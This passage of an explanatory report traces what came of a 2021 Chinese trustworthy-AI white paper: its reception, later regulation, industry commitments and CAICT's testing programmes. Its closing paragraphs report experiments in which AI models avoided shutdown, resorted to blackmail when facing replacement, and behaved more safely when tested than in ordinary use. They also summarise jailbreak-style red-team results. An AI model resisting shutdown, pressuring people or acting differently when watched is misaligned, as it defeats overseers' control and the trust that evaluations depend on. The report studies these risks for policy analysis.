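The framework sets no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum privacy loss (ε), a largest acceptable gap in approval rates between groups, or a minimum share of attacks that a model must withstand. The same thresholds could hardly suit both a loan model and a self-driving car, so it was reasonable to leave them to standards for each use. But until those standards existed, a company could follow every step, choose its own thresholds and declare itself trustworthy.

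Tao Dacheng had told He Wei that the first task was to quantify the four qualities in the technology layer. Wang's slides call these qualities Tao's "four rulers", but none of the definitions there includes a unit of measurement, and the definition of fairness is circular because it says only that AI "treats all users fairly".

Progress in measuring stability, privacy, fairness and explainability was uneven. Engineers could already measure stability against a known attack by how often the attack succeeded or how small a change was enough to fool the model. Differential privacy measures privacy loss with a number, ε, but it covers only one kind of leak. There were many measures of fairness but no agreement on which to use. Explainability was furthest behind. Li, Zhou and colleagues write that researchers still seldom evaluated it quantitatively, and the same was true of transparency and accountability,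 for which they mostly point to checklists. An outside tester could confirm that the bank gave a reason with every refusal, but had no agreed way to score whether it was the real reason.

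## How was the white paper received, and what came of its proposals?

The first press coverage did not discuss whether the framework would work. In *China Daily* on 20 July 2021, He Wei opened a general article on the Shanghai conference with the five risks, then moved on to Ant Group's fraud detection and an executive's appeal for more "manageable" blockchains. Matt Sheehan's MacroPolo article of 18 August examined the white paper more closely.

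Sheehan saw the white paper's long survey of foreign work, including projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation, as a sign of how ideas reach Chinese policymakers. Americans who criticise China's use of AI rarely get a hearing there, but debates in other countries about surveillance, privacy and safety can filter into Chinese policy circles. By 2021 concerns about privacy had clearly done so, though concerns about state surveillance had not. Sheehan thought foreigners could use such debates to influence Chinese policy, though probably not to stop the worst abuses.

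Sheehan also thought that tests of explainability or robustness might help researchers measure and improve those qualities, as ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, had done for computer vision. Sheehan expected CAICT's early tests to be crude. The comparison works better for robustness than for explainability, because ImageNet checked answers against correct labels and nobody had a set of correct explanations to check against.

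By January 2022 Sheehan had become more guarded. Sheehan (2022), in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, described three approaches to AI governance that were competing inside the Chinese state:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote rules for online algorithms, with a focus on public opinion.
- CAICT developed tests and certificates for trustworthy AI.
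- The Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines and asked companies and laboratories to set up their own review committees.

Sheehan thought the internet regulator clearly had the upper hand but might still need CAICT. The regulator's draft rules required companies to explain their algorithms, and somebody had to decide what counted as an explanation. MIIT's leaders had not issued their own policy on trustworthy AI, and Sheehan thought that whether they did would show how much backing CAICT's approach had.

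Sheehan also warned that the certificates could become "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an official body profits from issuing approvals that do little for safety. CAICT was open to this suspicion because it had a stake in testing.

### Two slips in CSET's summary

The short summary at the start of CSET's translation misdescribes two points. According to the summary, the white paper recommends federated learning and differential privacy to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks, but CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend both as ways to protect personal data. The two methods can help against some attacks, such as attempts to work out whose records a model was trained on, but they would not stop a hacker from breaking into a server or a doctored image from fooling an image-recognition system.

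The summary also lists "a cautious approach" to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. CAICT and JD Explore Academy actually urge researchers to start early, both on possible routes to AGI and on how to make it trustworthy. CSET may have been thinking of the interest in trustworthiness, which suggests some concern about the risks. But the two organizations also call for more AGI research, and a reader who saw only the summary could conclude that a ministry's think tank wanted China to hold back.

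### More rules, but no general AI law

The white paper's recommendations have four audiences:

- Government should pass more legislation on trustworthy AI.
- Researchers should study its different qualities together, and begin work on AGI early.
- Companies should build trustworthiness into their products from the design stage onwards.
- Industry bodies should organise standards and testing, and help to create a market for AI insurance.

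China did pass more legislation, but the white paper contributed little to it. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, but legislators had published a first draft in October 2020, well before the white paper came out. In April 2022 CAICT published a broader survey of AI policy, technology and governance, the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper*. Its Chinese text treats the Personal Information Protection Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law as the legal foundation for governing AI, and says that China still had no unified AI law.

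In August 2021, a month after the white paper, the internet regulator released draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in apps like TikTok. Some of the draft's thirty rules resembled the white paper's demands, such as a duty to explain an algorithm that had harmed users' rights. Others were unrelated, such as a duty to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The white paper probably didn't prompt the draft, since a different agency wrote it and must have begun work before July.

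There is a better case that the white paper influenced the regulator's three-year plan for governing all internet algorithms, which MIIT co-signed. The plan mentions trustworthy algorithms, and Sheehan thought the regulator had probably added references like this at the request of other ministries. If so, CAICT's vocabulary had reached a national policy document within months. But this is an inference from the plan's wording, and CAICT was not alone in using the term "trustworthy AI".

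The algorithm rules have since come into force, and China has added others for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks, developers had filed nearly 2,500 "deep synthesis" algorithms, the kind used to make deepfakes, and 252 generative AI products with the authorities by November 2024. Some developers must also carry out security assessments and ethics reviews, especially if their systems could sway public opinion or endanger lives. The white paper had recommended such checks, and an agency other than CAICT designed the rules that made them compulsory for these developers.

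A general AI law has made less progress. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in late 2025 that the State Council had announced plans for one in 2023 but that the legislature's later plans were vaguer. The law was still under consideration but was not urgent. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who led the drafting of a model AI law, called the existing rules fragmented and wanted the government to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed a general AI law yet.

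CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, describes China's approach as targeted rules for particular uses. Its list of recent measures contains no general law, but it includes draft rules on AI ethics that MIIT and other departments issued in August 2025 and a guide to safety standards that an MIIT committee issued a month earlier. MIIT had thus begun to issue the kind of documents Sheehan was waiting for, more than three years later and labeled as ethics and safety documents.

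### Promises from companies

Companies have made public promises that resemble parts of the framework. The industry alliance AIIA released safety commitments in December 2024, and 17 companies signed them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* By January 2026, according to CAICT, 22 companies had signed, and 18 companies had disclosed what they were doing, giving 43 examples in total.

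In July 2025 CAICT led the drafting of an expanded version for CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) includes commitments to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before release, protect data and tell the public about a model's limits. The 2021 white paper raised similar points. But none of the framework's seven commitments mentions bias or discrimination, so one of the white paper's five characteristics is largely missing. The transparency commitment covers what a model can do and where it fails, but not explanations of individual decisions.

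These promises were probably modeled most closely on foreign ones. AI Frontiers describes them as largely mirroring those of the global industry, and 16 leading AI companies had signed a similar set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The promises are voluntary. CAICT suggests that tests could confirm whether companies' disclosures are true, which implies that signing the promises and publishing disclosures are not enough.

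The recommendations on research and insurance are harder to trace. In its 2022 white paper, CAICT still called research that combined qualities such as stability, privacy and fairness a future trend, because most studies examined them separately. CAICT was still promoting insurance in its December 2024 report, as a way for companies to share risks that could cost a lot of money but do little harm to society. That doesn't mean that many insurers were selling such policies or that many companies were buying them.

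### Sixteen systems, then certificates

Testing is the proposal with the clearest record, mainly because CAICT could carry it out. In 2020, before CAICT's evaluation programme of April 2021, AIIA published the results of its first trustworthiness assessments, which covered 16 commercial AI systems from 11 companies. CAICT later called them an important reference for buyers. Testing was therefore already under way when the white paper gave it a rationale and a list of subjects.

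In November 2021 CAICT issued its first trustworthy AI certificates for face-recognition systems. Sheehan, who reported this, did not say which companies received them or how hard the test was. The choice of face recognition made sense because companies that sold it had their own reasons to want a certificate. A state television programme had exposed businesses that collected customers' facial data unlawfully, the Supreme People's Court had issued guidance on the technology in August, and the new privacy law took effect in November.

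Companies also had reasons to join CAICT's plan for trustworthy face recognition, which combined standards and testing with industry events. Biometric Update's *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group* (2022) reports a claimed membership of 100 by 20 January 2022. Two months later, CAICT began to assess how mobile apps handle face data, for example when people log in with their faces, according to Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022). CAICT assessed only apps whose developers applied, so the assessment could reward careful companies, but careless ones could avoid it by not applying.

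### Testing chatbots

CAICT and AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Later that year, CAICT reported that the benchmark had more than 500,000 test inputs and more than 80 templates for prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. By January 2026, CAICT counted more than a million items of test data.

In the summer of 2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, compared CAICT's safety benchmark with two other Chinese ones. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that only CAICT's was updated regularly, with new results every quarter. But Ding thought its scope was shrinking. The first round had tested whether models showed an appetite for power or hostility to humanity, while the May 2025 update covered only hallucination (models making things up). Ding repeated this criticism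 in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, but withdrew it in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding detailed tests of coding models that the earlier review had missed.

Those tests, from July 2025, covered 15 models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China gives some of the results:

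- People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.
- 9.5 percent of outputs could have caused real harm without any changes.
- The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced tricks.
- They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

These findings are useful and more specific than anything in the 2021 framework. CAICT also published them even though they reflect badly on China's leading AI companies, which counts against the suspicion that it only sells approval. However, ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most results, so a bank choosing between two models can't tell which is risky, and the company behind a bad model suffers no embarrassment. Anonymous scores can't help buyers choose, which is what CAICT had praised the 2020 assessments for doing.

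What the tests measure has also changed. The 2021 framework covered qualities such as security, fairness and reproducibility, which could be assessed in any country. CAICT wrote in a November 2025 report on AI safety, summarised by AI Safety in China, that Chinese benchmarks concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on malicious intentions and the risks of the most advanced models. A model might do well on a compliance test by refusing to discuss a banned political topic, but that result would not show whether the model is reliable.

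CAICT invited companies to register for a wider round of tests in June and July 2026, with certificates to follow. ChinAI lists tests of AI smartphones, of platforms that companies use to develop models, and of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

### From trustworthy AI to AI safety

CAICT has kept referring to the 2021 white paper, but has relied on it less as AI has changed. In its 2022 survey, CAICT listed trustworthiness as one of three directions for the whole field, along with innovation and engineering. It also reprinted the white paper's framework diagram and called trustworthy AI a bridge between governance and industry practice.

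In March 2023, Wang gave a presentation to a UN trade and development audience that applied the framework to two kinds of algorithm the internet regulator had begun to regulate. For recommendation algorithms, Wang suggested letting users report content they dislike and adding variety so that people don't always see similar content. For deepfakes, Wang proposed a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark that regulators could use to trace the source. Wang's process also included filing algorithms with the authorities, as the new rules required. By this stage the law was shaping how CAICT used the framework, and there is less sign that the framework influenced the law.

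In December 2024, CAICT described its risk report as a continuation of the 2021 research and adopted the same five characteristics as guiding principles. But the steps it set out for companies came from risk management: identify a risk, assess it, then respond.

In the January 2026 report, CAICT names the 2021 white paper as one of four earlier publications it built on. CAICT now sorts measures into management and technology, and by the stages of developing, deploying and using AI, instead of structuring the report around the five characteristics. The companies CAICT thanks for their help include JD's competitor Alibaba but not JD, which co-wrote the 2021 paper.

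Much of the new material concerns problems not anticipated in the 2021 framework, including hallucination. In CAICT's tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 percent. CAICT recommends checking answers against reliable sources and separately checking that they match what the user asked. AI agents bring further dangers because they can act. For example, an attacker who finds a flaw in an agent's software may be able to run commands on its owner's computer.

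CAICT also discusses models that resist control, and cites foreign experiments. Palisade Research, an American group, found that OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a scenario in which it faced being switched off. These tests were artificial, but they show that the 2021 framework, which asked for systems that people could take over, assumed a system would not interfere when they tried. That assumption holds for a loan model that has no way of interfering with its off switch, but may fail for an agent that can edit the shutdown script.

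According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave AGI-related loss of control a medium-to-low priority in its November 2025 report, because the harm would be very great but was unlikely in the near term. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation, which is close to the white paper's 2021 position on AGI.

Deception by models could do more damage to CAICT's own programme, because third-party evaluation, the white paper's main proposal for the industry, depends on a system behaving the same way for the tester as for the customer. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely during tests than in ordinary use. It suggests disguising tests as routine tasks and monitoring the reasoning models write down before answering. It also admits that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate, and that hallucination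 and bias are hard to quantify.
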